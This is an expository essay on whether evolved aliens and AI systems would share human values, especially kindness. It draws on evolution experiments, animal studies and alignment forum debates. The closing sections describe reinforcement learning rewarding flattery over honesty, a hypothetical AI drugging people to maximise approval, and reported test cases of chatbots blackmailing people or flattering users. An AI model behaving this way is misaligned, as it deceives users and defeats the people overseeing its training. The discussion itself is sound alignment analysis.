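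This weakens forecasts about aliens, who would be more distant from us than any two species on Earth are from each other. The philosopher Russell Powell also points out that when two lineages evolve the same trait because they inherited the same way of building a body, the repetition is evidence about that inheritance rather than about life in general. Only repeats between very distant lineages are much use for thinking about other planets. Powell still finds enough of those to think that minds of some kind may be a regular product of complex life.

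The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum is more hopeful. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), he argues that aliens will also be products of natural selection, so they will have to find energy, move about, avoid being eaten and communicate, and physics allows only a limited number of ways to do these things. That seems right for movement and senses but is less clear for values, because there may be many more possible values than ways of moving.

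### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Using bacteria, Richard Lenski has come fairly close to replaying the tape, which Gould thought nobody could do. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor. Each lives in its own flask of broth with a little glucose. Every day researchers move a hundredth of each culture to fresh broth, and every 500 generations they freeze samples that can be revived later.

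The twelve populations evolved alike in most ways. All of them evolved faster growth and larger cells. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two populations typically differed in fitness by only a few percent. Useful mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same spot in the DNA.

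The exception involves citrate, a second food in the broth that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. One population had begun to live on it by generation 31,500 and grew several times larger as a result. The other eleven still couldn't use it after more than 65,000 generations, although their broth always contained it.

There were two likely explanations. The change needed either one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only after certain others had happened. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from the successful population and letting them evolve again. If the cause were a single rare mutation, old samples should have evolved the ability to use citrate as often as recent ones. They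 found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among another 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. In replays from 16 points in the population's history, it reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change must have made it more likely.

According to *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, the order of mutations makes a lasting difference only if their effects depend on earlier mutations, as when one is useful only in the presence of others. The ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but stronger mutations for using glucose were spreading at the time and would have crowded it out. It then became harmful. It was slightly useful again after the bacteria had adapted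 to acetate, one of their own waste products. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* adds that big improvements had by then become rare enough for weak citrate users to survive. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes the innovation as depending on a lull in competition.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that any of this shows contingency. When they grew another strain of *E. coli* with citrate as its only food, it evolved the ability to use citrate within 12 to 100 generations. They also followed Lenski's procedure but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, and citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. A broken gene in Lenski's strain makes citrate harder to use fully. Minnich and Hovde think all twelve flasks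 would probably have evolved citrate use quickly with the other strain.

They may well be right about the other strain, but the outcome still depends on a strain's history. The broken gene is an accident of one strain's past, and it seems to have determined whether the change took weeks or fifteen years. A forecaster who knew only that the flask held bacteria and uneaten citrate could not have predicted which would happen. Their argument also doesn't explain why later samples in the replays did better than early ones.

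In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and grew them on another sugar, maltose. The populations performed very differently at first, but after another 1,000 generations they were nearly equal. Selection had made them perform alike at the task it acted on. It did much less to make them alike inside, and populations that do equally well in their usual broth often differ in how well they do on other foods. Values could easily follow the same pattern, as they would if band-dwellers all shared their fish but for different reasons.

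### What do clever animals want?

Intelligence of some sort evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses, whose brains are organized very differently. Chimpanzees fish for termites with stems, New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs, and some octopuses carry halves of coconut shells to hide in. The last ancestor that apes share with crows lived more than 300 million years ago, and the last one that apes share with octopuses lived much earlier.

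These feats show little about motives. In most laboratory tests, an animal solves a puzzle to get food, so the experimenter has supplied the motive. An octopus that opens a jar to get the crab inside shows only that it can open jars and wants the crab. To find out what else animals want, researchers have to give them choices that involve no food, or in which the food goes to another individual.

Chimpanzees give mixed results in such tests. Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) let chimpanzees choose between food for themselves alone and the same food plus an equal portion for a neighbour. The chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when a neighbour was there to receive the food. But Felix Warneken and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees would unfasten a door to let another chimpanzee reach food, although they gained nothing by it. Perhaps chimpanzees respond more to seeing another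 struggle to reach food than to seeing a neighbour without any.

Bonobos and chimpanzees have similar minds but treat outsiders very differently. They separated only about one or two million years ago and are about equally good at solving problems. Chimpanzees patrol their borders and sometimes kill their neighbours. When Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare (2013) gave bonobos a pile of food and a door they could open, many let a stranger in to share it. Anyone who had seen only one of the two species would have guessed wrong about how the other treats outsiders.

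Crows and their relatives live in pairs or groups, and some of their motives look familiar. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton (2001) found that scrub jays that had been watched while hiding food later moved it to new places, but only if they had stolen from other birds. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar (2010) saw ravens sit with the victim of a fight and preen it, especially if the two were already on good terms. The ravens might feel sympathy, or they might be maintaining an alliance. The behaviour is much the same either way, so the motive is hard to infer from it, as it was with the formulas for cooperation.

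Octopuses differ most from us. Robyn Crook (2021) found that they avoid a place where they received a painful injection and come to prefer one where they received an anaesthetic, so they apparently want the pain to stop. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson (1999) gave eight octopuses a floating pill bottle, and two repeatedly shot water at it so that it drifted around the tank and came back. They seem to have got nothing out of this except something to do. Most octopuses show no sign of wanting company, and a mother's care ends when her eggs hatch.

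The three lineages clearly share only a few traits. They want food, they avoid injury, and at least some of them explore or play. These overlap with Bostrom's cautious guesses about aliens. Attachment to particular others appears in apes and crows but not in most octopuses, so it seems to depend on living with the same individuals for a long time. These comparisons provide no evidence about a sense of duty, because nobody knows how to test for one in an octopus.

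### Are human values mammalian?

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that much of what people value predates humans. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They wanted a better starting guess for machines that learn what people want by watching them.

For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems that all mammals have: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The grief system, for example, is active when a young animal loses its mother, and it drives animals to seek each other's company. The circuits lie mostly deep in the brain, below the cortex, which varies much more between species. Sarma and Hay infer that the basis of human values may be simpler than the complexity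 of human society suggests. They add that mammalian values are not the same as human values, and that they leave out competing theories of emotion.

The proposal is useful for imagining alternative minds because it shows which part to replace. We can keep the cognition and the thousands of years of culture, replace the human motives with those of an octopus, and consider what would result. An animal that felt no care for its hatchlings and no grief at separation might still develop laws and science, but its songs presumably wouldn't be about missing someone.

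It is weaker as a forecast, because the seven systems fit too many ways of life. Among mammals, tigers live alone, bonobos welcome strangers and naked mole-rats serve a queen. From the list we can predict that an animal can care for others, but not which others or how much. The word "mammalian" may also be too narrow, since ravens form lasting bonds and play. Either these motives are older than mammals or they evolved more than once, and which of these is true matters a great deal for predicting what aliens would value.

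Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between cultures are only on the surface. They imagine two friends choosing a restaurant. One suggests Indian and the other Italian, but the first really wants spicy food and the second wants noodles, so Thai food suits them both. Some conflicts can be resolved this way, but a shared mammalian value doesn't help when the conflict arises because both sides want the same thing, as when two stags fight over the same hinds.

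They propose testing their idea by having a program infer goals from videos of people, other mammals and animals that aren't mammals, and comparing the results. If the goals inferred for people and dogs were similar and those for octopuses were very different, that would support their idea. But the problem of the preening ravens would also apply to a program that works from behaviour, so its results would depend partly on the assumptions about motives built into it.

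### One technological species

Unlike chimpanzees and ravens, humans build radio telescopes. They are our only example of a species that does, and we can calculate how much we can learn from one example.

Take the habit of mourning the dead. Let *p* be the share of technological species that mourn. Before looking at any of them, a reasoner might treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. Then the reasoner notices that humans mourn. This observation is more probable if *p* is high, in direct proportion, so each value of *p* now gets a weight of 2*p*. The new average is

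∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

So one case moves the estimate only from 1/2 to 2/3, and there is still one chance in four that most technological species don't mourn. After seeing the trait in *s* out of *n* independent species, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

After a single case, the starting assumption matters as much as the observation. Someone who began as if they had already seen nine species that mourn and nine that don't would move only from 0.50 to 0.52. Someone who thought such traits are usually either almost universal or almost absent would end up above 2/3.

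A further problem arises if the trait affects which species ask the question, as curiosity about other minds does. Let *p* now be the share of intelligent species that have this curiosity. A species without it would never do this calculation, so whoever does will find that their own species is curious, whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001. Because that observation was certain either way, it can't favour one value of *p* over another, and the average stays at 1/2. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain kinds of beings can make the observation.

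The argument assumes there are enough intelligent species for somebody to ask the question whatever the value of *p*. Some philosophers also dispute the next step, because they think a reasoner's own existence is evidence that beings of that kind are common. On their rule, the average goes back up to 2/3.

Most traits fall between mourning and curiosity. Suppose that species whose members cooperate with strangers are ten times as likely to get as far as asking the question. The chance that an asker belongs to a cooperative species is then 10*p*/(10*p* + 1 − *p*), and the updated average for *p* is about 0.56. We therefore learn very little from human cooperation about how common the trait is among intelligent species. A forecaster who cares only about species with telescopes can still expect cooperation to be common among them, because building telescopes requires it, but the human example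 would add almost nothing to that expectation.

### Why a thousand species may be one case

When biologists compare species, they count how many times a trait arose, rather than how many species have it now. For example, suppose we want to know how many clever species feed their young after birth or hatching. All eight living species of great ape, including humans, do. But they inherited the habit from the same ancestors, so they count as one case, and adding the other seven species to humans still leaves us with a sample of one.

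| What counts as a case | Cases with the trait | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1 of 1 | 2/3 |
| Each species of great ape | 8 of 8 | 9/10 |
| All great apes together | 1 of 1 | 2/3 |
| Apes and crows | 2 of 2 | 3/4 |
| Apes, crows and octopuses | 2 of 3 | 3/5 |

Treating each ape as a separate case raises the estimate to 9/10 without any new evidence. Adding crows is a real improvement, because milk feeding in mammals and nest feeding in birds evolved separately. Adding octopuses lowers the estimate below its value with humans alone. The three lineages are still a very small sample, chosen for being clever and well studied.

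Even apes and octopuses are not completely independent. Both descend from an animal that already had nerve cells, and both still use dopamine and serotonin to carry signals between those cells. If octopuses avoid pain in something like the way we do, that may be partly because of this inheritance, which an alien with a different chemistry might not share. The bacteria, termites and mole-rats are not completely independent either. As far as anyone knows, everything alive on Earth descends from a single common ancestor, so no species here can show what evolution does from a different start.

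## Work through one value: would other evolved minds be kind?

Nobody can compare life on Earth with life that started separately, so a forecast about any one value rests largely on argument. People have argued more about kindness than about most values, mostly in forum posts and comments. The arguments came mainly from people who wanted to know whether an artificial intelligence would spare them.

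Kindness here means some concern for what others want, for its own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this from wanting good things to exist. Suppose some aliens love pleasure, and could use the atoms in a human body to create far more of it than the human will ever feel. If they care about nothing else, they will take the body apart. Kind aliens would count the human's wish to live as a reason not to kill him, even if they had a better use for the atoms.

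Carlsmith compares kindness to liberal tolerance. He doesn't think a kind person has to adopt everyone's preferences, since some people are sadists. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their garages. The neighbours may think this a waste, but they should leave the sect alone unless, say, somebody in one of the houses is torturing a child. Carlsmith also thinks we should help others on their own terms when this takes little effort and few resources. Anyone who predicts kind aliens is therefore predicting that they would help others a little and show restraint for reasons beyond fear of reprisals.

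### Other ways to earn trust

*Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) argues against expecting kindness from other minds. Soares was answering people who hoped that an AI raised among other agents would become kind much as humans did. As he describes their view, sociopaths haven't taken over the human population because people are good at spotting anyone who only pretends to care, so people do better by caring sincerely. His four reasons for doubt concern AI, but a forecaster can also apply them to evolved minds, where some of them are weaker.

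Other evolved minds might not be kind, partly because other traits could also have earned them trust. Kind human ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. Adopting some of a partner's aims is one way to become trustworthy, but a creature could also build a record of honesty, have a mind that others can read, or merge with its allies.

The logic is sound, since cooperation alone doesn't reveal a motive. But some of these alternatives to kindness suit software better than animals. A program might let another program inspect its code, but animals living in a band can't show each other their thoughts to prove that they mean to return a favour. They can build a record of honesty, but this gives them no reason to behave well when nobody will find out. Real concern for their partners would give them one, and so might a horror of breaking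 promises. Evolved creatures therefore have fewer alternatives to kindness than programs do, though they still have some.

### How many things had to go right?

Soares also argues that many details of human kindness depend on human ancestry. Aliens that partly adopt their partners' aims might differ from humans in how far they adopt them, how long they stay patient, which kinds of cheating they notice and how they guard against fakers. For example, power corrupts people, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien. Its human friends wouldn't expect the betrayal, because humans don't have that weakness.

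One reader of the post replied that kindness occurs often and reliably in nature, so it is better called contingent than unnatural. The bonobos that let strangers share their food offer some support for this.

Another reader had reviewed much of the work on shard theory. The theory treats a mind's values as separate influences on its decisions, called shards, which form during its lifetime as it learns what is rewarding in particular situations. A girl might have one shard that makes her want sweets and another that makes her want her brother to laugh. The reader agreed that kindness won't appear by default, but thought it might have a basin of attraction, meaning a range of starting points that lead to much the same result. Nobody has measured how wide this basin is, but if it is wide, species with quite different histories could all end up kind.

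Yudkowsky's own list of things that made humans kind includes their need to trade favours, their inability to track exactly who owes what, living among allies and using empathy to understand each other. He takes the length of the list as a sign that kindness is rare. The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if each item adds some kindness by itself, other species will probably have a few of the same items, or different ones with a similar effect.

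The disagreement is partly about how the factors combine. Suppose each factor has a 50% chance of being present in a given species, independently of the others.

| Number of factors | Share of species that are kind if any one factor is enough | Share if all the factors are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A list of ten factors can therefore make kindness either almost universal or almost unknown. Christiano thinks the factors on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions that add up. This seems right for some factors, since a person who isn't moved by other people's pain may still treat them well out of a sense of fairness. Soares could answer that a species with only two or three of the factors would be kind in a way too different from human kindness to help us much. The even chances are made up, and real factors probably aren't independent,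 because a species that trades favours is also likely to have allies living nearby.

### Feeling someone else's pain

Soares suspects that people understand each other with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. When a man imagines his friend's burnt hand, he feels something like pain, which gives him a reason to help. A mind that used separate machinery to understand others might know exactly how much another's burn hurts and not be bothered by it.

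This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would develop empathy, but it is partly a reason to expect empathy in social animals. Soares thinks evolution might easily have found the shortcut, because machinery for understanding oneself also works on others of the same species. The machinery may even have evolved first for keeping track of rivals, and animals later used it to understand themselves. Neither idea depends on anything peculiar to humans, so if Soares is right about people, band-dwellers might well feel each other's pain too, though they might feel much less for a visitor whose mind worked differently.

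Sharing someone's pain also doesn't guarantee sympathy. Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI, suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that we find a friend's suffering unpleasant but an enemy's pleasant. He thinks we innately recognise our own kind by faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These cues reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An alien species would presumably rely on different cues, and a human might not show any of them.

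Peter Turchin, who studies the history of warfare, concludes that aliens who evolved under pressures like ours would probably exterminate us without qualms. Most people are reluctant to kill other people, so a side that wants to exterminate its enemies first has to portray them as less than human. Aliens wouldn't need this step, because we aren't members of their species. But people often sympathize with other species, as when they nurse a sick cat, so similar pressures might also produce aliens who would nurse us.

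### Would kindness survive reflection?

Suppose a creature feels kindness towards anyone it can see but nothing for those far away. If it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone or discard the feeling as a quirk. Soares argues that small differences in how minds settle such conflicts can lead to very different values. He also imagines a mind that is kind to particular people but ruthless when it thinks about strategy in general. If it decided the strategic thinking was correct, it might remove its own kindness and find another way to win trust.

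The reader who knew shard theory replied that a mind that values kindness, and approves of valuing it, will avoid changes it can see would destroy that kindness. This seems right, but it only protects kindness the mind already approves of, and the reader agreed that reaching that point is probably difficult.

Reflection seems to have made humans kinder. Soares thinks that people have widened their concern as they gained knowledge and power, by nurturing something already in them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is less sure this will continue. Someone who stops believing in gods stops trying to please them without becoming less caring, and Habryka thinks a much wiser mind might likewise find the idea of "what a rat wants" too confused to act on, or see no reason to favour existing creatures over others it could create. Christiano doubts that people would give up most of their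 kindness to existing creatures, however long they thought about it, but nobody has reflected for long enough to settle the matter.

### Why care about strangers?

Kindness towards friends is easier to explain than kindness towards strangers, and humans and aliens would be strangers to each other. Soares suggests that humans developed wide concern for others because their success depended on people besides their relatives, and they couldn't work out what each favour was worth, so they relied on general goodwill. On this account, they then built a civilisation before selection had time to limit this goodwill to people who could repay it.

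A rough calculation shows that the timing is plausible. In the simplest model, a trait that reduces its bearers' offspring by a fraction *s* has its odds in the population multiplied by 1 − *s* each generation. For the trait to fall from 99% of the population to 1%, the odds have to drop from 99 to 1/99, which takes about

2 × ln(99)/*s*

generations. If goodwill towards strangers reduced offspring by 1%, this would take about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. Humans began farming only about 12,000 years ago. A species that took a million years to get from farming to spaceflight would have lost such a trait on the way, unless the goodwill paid for itself.

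The suggestion also makes the forecast about the band-dwellers more definite. If they were clever enough to track favours exactly before they began to live in bands, they might never have needed general goodwill. They could then be excellent neighbours to each other without caring about anyone else.

Soares imagines a species of ant-people who turned out this way. They would happily kill humans and lay eggs in the corpses, but they keep the peace because humans are well defended. The humans like them anyway, and draw cartoons in which ant-people discover the meaning of friendship. The ant-people reply that the humans are appealing to feelings that selection never gave ant-people. Trade might go smoothly for centuries, and an observer could easily mistake it for affection until one side became weak. Soares thinks humans should still be kind to the ant-people, because human kindness doesn't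 depend on getting any in return.

Other histories could produce active hostility. In Cato Unbound (2014), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, who imagines a species that evolved alongside an intelligent rival, with each preying on the other. Such a species might automatically hate other intelligent ones. Hanson accepts that a species' origins might still explain its behavior when it is a thousand years ahead of us, but doubts they would explain the behavior of much more advanced aliens. If he is right, the ant-people might become gentler over time, and the descendants of a kind species might become less kind.

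### Is human compassion innate?

In 2025 Byrnes and several commenters discussed where human compassion comes from. Byrnes had imagined being offered rewards for hurting aliens so far away that neither they nor anyone else could ever affect him. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering would feel bad to him, and that feeling would be as real as the pain of stubbing his toe.

One commenter thought people mostly learn this sort of compassion from their culture. For most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day, and few people today object to eating meat. On this view, concern for all beings came from deliberate reasoning, and people who heard enough of that reasoning eventually came to feel the concern themselves. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them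 want to. He also thought every movement draws on some feeling people already have, such as compassion, a sense of justice or spite, which is why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

Both may be right, if instinct supplies the feeling and culture affects how far it extends. In that case, a forecaster who knew exactly how a species evolved still couldn't predict from that alone how it would treat us. Human societies with much the same instincts have differed greatly in how they treated slaves and animals.

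Another commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep taking the rewards for hurting the aliens. Byrnes agreed and explained that he uses human kindness only to show that kindness is possible, not to estimate how common it is.

Power might also make aliens less kind, since any who reached Earth would probably be much stronger than we are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that some human decency depends on a slight chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out. A being that could never be caught might lose this restraint. But he points out that people also take pride in how they would look to someone who can't catch them, such as a cartoon character, and that a few rulers have held great power for decades without becoming monsters. He went back and forth on the question for a long time.

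### A trace of kindness

Christiano argues for a much smaller degree of kindness than the one discussed so far. He asks whether a mind would spend even a millionth or a trillionth of its resources on giving weaker creatures what they want. Humans seem to spend at least a millionth. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, and animal charities spend more than a millionth of that, which is about $100 million.

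He reasons that evolved minds have a jumble of preferences, and that the more preferences a mind has, the more likely at least one is kind. Selection would do little to remove so small a burden. Population genetics supports this step. As a rule of thumb, chance matters more than selection when a trait's effect on the number of offspring is well below 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the size of the breeding population. In a population of 10,000, that threshold is 1/20,000, or fifty times one millionth.

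But selection this weak can't favour a trace of kindness either, so whether a species has that trace depends on how its minds happen to work. Having many preferences doesn't make kindness much more likely if almost none of the possible preferences are kind. A species with a billion preferences might have several about leaves and none about what other creatures want.

Christiano argues that kindness can't be all that rare, because the only technological species we know is kind. He adds that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so we didn't pick kindness merely because humans have it. If we asked whether aliens make art, we might be treating a human peculiarity as universal. His point removes one source of bias, but the observer selection effect remains, since kinder species may be more likely to get as far as building an AI.

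### What would a trace buy?

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If aliens took over the Sun and left us a billionth of its output, we could have about twice the light we get now. If they left us only a trillionth, we would get about 1/450 of the light we get now, and the oceans would freeze. But if they controlled a hundred billion stars like the Sun, a trillionth of the total would be a tenth of one star's output, or more than two hundred million times the sunlight Earth receives.

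A trace of kindness would protect us only when sparing us required little sacrifice. Christiano notes that people who care a little about cows still kill them when it serves some other purpose, though not if the reason is trivial enough. A trace of kindness also wouldn't give humanity any say over the rest of the universe, which Soares and Yudkowsky would regard as a tragedy even if everyone on Earth lived happily.

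They also doubt that a trace of kindness would be the right sort. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, describes several ways slight concern could go wrong. A powerful mind might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. Its other preferences could also interfere, just as human conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could. These examples are about AI, but aliens could make the same mistakes.

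Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is, because ordinary people who want to help someone ask what the person wants and stop if the person hates the result. Another commenter added that anyone afraid of doing harm could simply leave the weaker species alone. These replies work if the aliens care about what we say we want. If they care about some improved version of us, asking won't help, and Soares suspects that much human kindness works this way. Given five dollars to spend on fish, he would rather help them become creatures that understand friendship than give them what they want now.

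### The numerical guesses

The best-known estimate of the chance that evolved aliens would be kind is about 5%. One commenter on Christiano's argument gave it, with a question mark, as Yudkowsky's "wild guess" and said it sounded about right. According to another forum user's transcript, Yudkowsky gave the same figure in a debate with the programmer George Hotz, as the chance that aliens would be nice if he knew nothing else about them. The first commenter was much more pessimistic about AI and gave a 90% chance that the first superintelligent systems would have no kindness at all, but admitted that this number was mostly made up.

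Christiano gives no estimate for aliens and says he has no idea what conditions would make evolved life kind. For AI, he thinks the arguments could lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero. His comment persuaded one reader to raise their estimate for aliens above 5%. Another forum member gave visiting aliens at least a 50% chance of knowing as much about morality as the wisest humans, because they thought a clever species would be curious about moral facts. That estimate depends on moral facts existing, and it supports a prediction of kindness only if learning them would make the aliens kind.

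Soares guesses, without giving a number, that most aliens would not be happy to meet us. He suspects many would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller share would be friendly.

None of these people calculated their figures from a model, and they weren't all estimating the same thing. Perhaps only 5% of species would make some sacrifice to treat us well, while most would spend a trillionth of their wealth on us.

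### What would change their minds?

If animal studies found that several distantly related lineages help unrelated strangers who could never repay them, even when nobody is watching, a wide basin of attraction for kindness would look more likely. Finding a clever animal that deals honestly with strangers but never helps those with nothing to offer would support Soares's view.

Researchers could study how the factors combine in people who lack one of them. If people who feel hardly anything at the sight of pain still give some weight to what strangers want, kindness doesn't require that reaction. If losing any one factor usually eliminates kindness, Yudkowsky's long list is a good reason to expect few kind species.

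Historical evidence could inform the dispute between Byrnes and his commenter. If many isolated societies came to care about outsiders independently, that would suggest a strong innate tendency, whereas spread by teaching from a few places would favour a cultural explanation. Long-term studies of people who think hard about ethics might show whether they end up doing more or less for creatures that can't repay them, but the findings would apply only to humans.

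The strongest evidence against Christiano's argument would be an intelligent species that had plenty of resources to spare and used none of them to help anyone weaker.

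## Carry the reasoning over to artificial minds

Most people who argued about whether aliens would be kind were really asking about AI. A forecaster who applies a prediction about evolved minds to artificial ones has to check which steps in the reasoning relied on natural selection. A creature that evolved in bands shares its fish because ancestors who shared left more descendants. A chatbot has no such ancestors, so any generosity it shows must have another cause.

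### What each process selects

Natural selection changes how common different genes are, based on how many descendants each animal leaves. That is a single result for a whole life, and whatever the animal learned dies with it unless others copied it. Selection can therefore shape a brain only through the genes that guide its growth, and it often produces a simple urge that worked well enough. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of beavers, which plug holes where they hear running water but ignore a visible leak if an experimenter has silenced it. They seem to want the noise to stop more than they want a watertight dam.

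Developers first train language models on human text. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads part of a document and gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program compares this prediction with the word that follows. If the model gave that word a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. A method called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. A passage of a thousand words supplies about a thousand of these corrections.

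A model that predicts people well has to reproduce whatever guided their writing, including their values. It needs something like sympathy to continue a letter of condolence and something like malice to continue a villain's speech. Training on text could therefore leave the model with proxies that are copies of human values, good and bad. It could also leave stranger proxies, such as a liking for text that is easy to predict.

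Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or works through a task, a scorer rates the result, and the training program makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be an automatic test or a second program trained to imitate people's ratings. Like text training, reinforcement learning can change every weight, but it provides much less feedback. A pass or fail for an hour's work carries at most one bit of information about thousands of steps. In this respect, it is more like the single result of an animal's life.

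The traits that reinforcement leaves in a model depend on what the scorer rewards. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers. In 950 cases the honest answer is also the most pleasing, and in the other 50 the raters prefer a pleasing falsehood. A model that always pleases gets full marks, while one that always tells the truth gets 95%. The feedback favours flattery, although nobody asked for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots learned to flatter in much this way. If careful raters caught the falsehoods in those 50 cases, honesty would score higher.

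| | Natural selection | Training on human text | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Genes | Weights that predict human writing | Weights that produce high-scoring answers and actions |
| Feedback | Number of descendants | Error on each word | Score for an answer or a whole task |
| What the feedback acts on | The mix of genes in the next generation | Every weight | Every weight |
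| Proxies it could leave | Sweetness, a dislike of the sound of running water | Human values of all sorts, a liking for predictable text | Approval, passing the test |

### Why an AI could be stranger than an alien

Bostrom bases his short list of likely alien concerns on the fact that an evolved alien's ancestors had to find food, avoid injury and reproduce. No AI has a similar history. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that an AI would probably respond differently even to the same incentives. Human brains are made of slow nerve cells, grow according to DNA and run on limited energy. Under the pressures that made humans kind, a machine that works differently might come to value some other useful habit for its own sake. Soares compares hoping that all minds work like ours to knowing that horses taste good when cooked and expecting the same of every other vehicle.

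*Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the book's supplement, makes the point with a robot arm. The arm runs on electricity and works without soft skin or blood, though someone who had studied only living arms might expect it to need both, since an animal's arm fails without them. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness could likewise be useful in creatures built as we are and unnecessary in others. They therefore expect concern for outsiders to be more common among evolved aliens than among AIs.

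The point about the robot arm is sound, but it shows only that an AI could work without kindness. An engineer could also cover the arm in soft skin if customers wanted it, and customers do want kind chatbots. Whether they get them depends on whether training methods can produce kindness.

### Could anyone have foreseen ice cream?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can work out an AI's values from its training, however well they understand the training. *And it was surprisingly good* retells the best-known version of this argument, from the fourth chapter of their book. Aliens study early humans and learn that they crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens could reasonably predict that humans would come to like bear fat with honey and flakes of salt, but people mass-produce ice cream instead.

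Artificial sweeteners are a harder case. Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies almost none of the energy that a sweet tooth evolved to seek. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, developers can only train an AI through outward signs such as people's approval, and a more powerful AI might discover that drugging people produces the most approval. The summary adds that training might instead leave the AI with a preference as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Soares summed up the lesson as "You don't get what you train for" on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

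The writer who retold the argument also tested it by serving bear fat with honey and salt at a gathering of bloggers. Six of the ten or so tasters filled in a survey. On average, they rated the bear fat 8.5 out of 10 and, from memory, gave ice cream the same score. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one scored them equally. The tasters were volunteers who liked the idea, so the results are weak evidence about people in general, but the aliens' prediction no longer looks absurd.

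Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets don't sell it. Others answered that bears are very hard to farm. One reader thought aliens who had watched people tame wolves could have predicted cream and plant sugar, but another suspected this was much easier to say in hindsight.

How well the aliens do depends on what they try to predict. They can predict the kind of food humans will like, but not the specific product. If they predicted from the purpose of the craving that humans want energy, they would be wrong about sucralose, which people enjoy even though it provides almost none. Aliens who had examined a human tongue could have predicted that people would enjoy anything that activates its sweetness receptors, whether or not it provides energy. So the argument counts heavily against predicting a mind's values from its training goal, but less against predicting them by inspecting the mind.

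Even a good prediction about the kind of thing an AI wants might not be reassuring. The prediction "It will want signs of human approval" could be true of both a thoughtful assistant and the AI that drugs people.

### Why human text might bring AI nearer

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, defend nearly the opposite view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*: "You do get what you train for." They argue that natural selection is a poor guide to AI because it can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, and they think it is more like the way a person learns during life. If a child grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict with some confidence that she will think so too.

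The example works well for people, but it assumes a human child. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that culture affects us as it does because of how our brains work, and that another species would have reacted differently to every lesson. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a network trained on billions of documents has learned much of what the child is born with, but nobody has shown how much.

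The two sides also disagree over how to interpret bad behaviour by chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares list several cases as signs of alien drives, including models that blackmailed people in tests, flattered users excessively or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues call all of this distinctly human, since people do it too, and add that it is rare. That is a fair point about praising Hitler, but almost anything a person has ever done counts as "human", so their theory is about as hard to refute as the one they attack. A better test would be harmful behaviour that no human motive could explain. One commenter on their essay observed that a mind doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a very powerful selfish human would be dangerous too.

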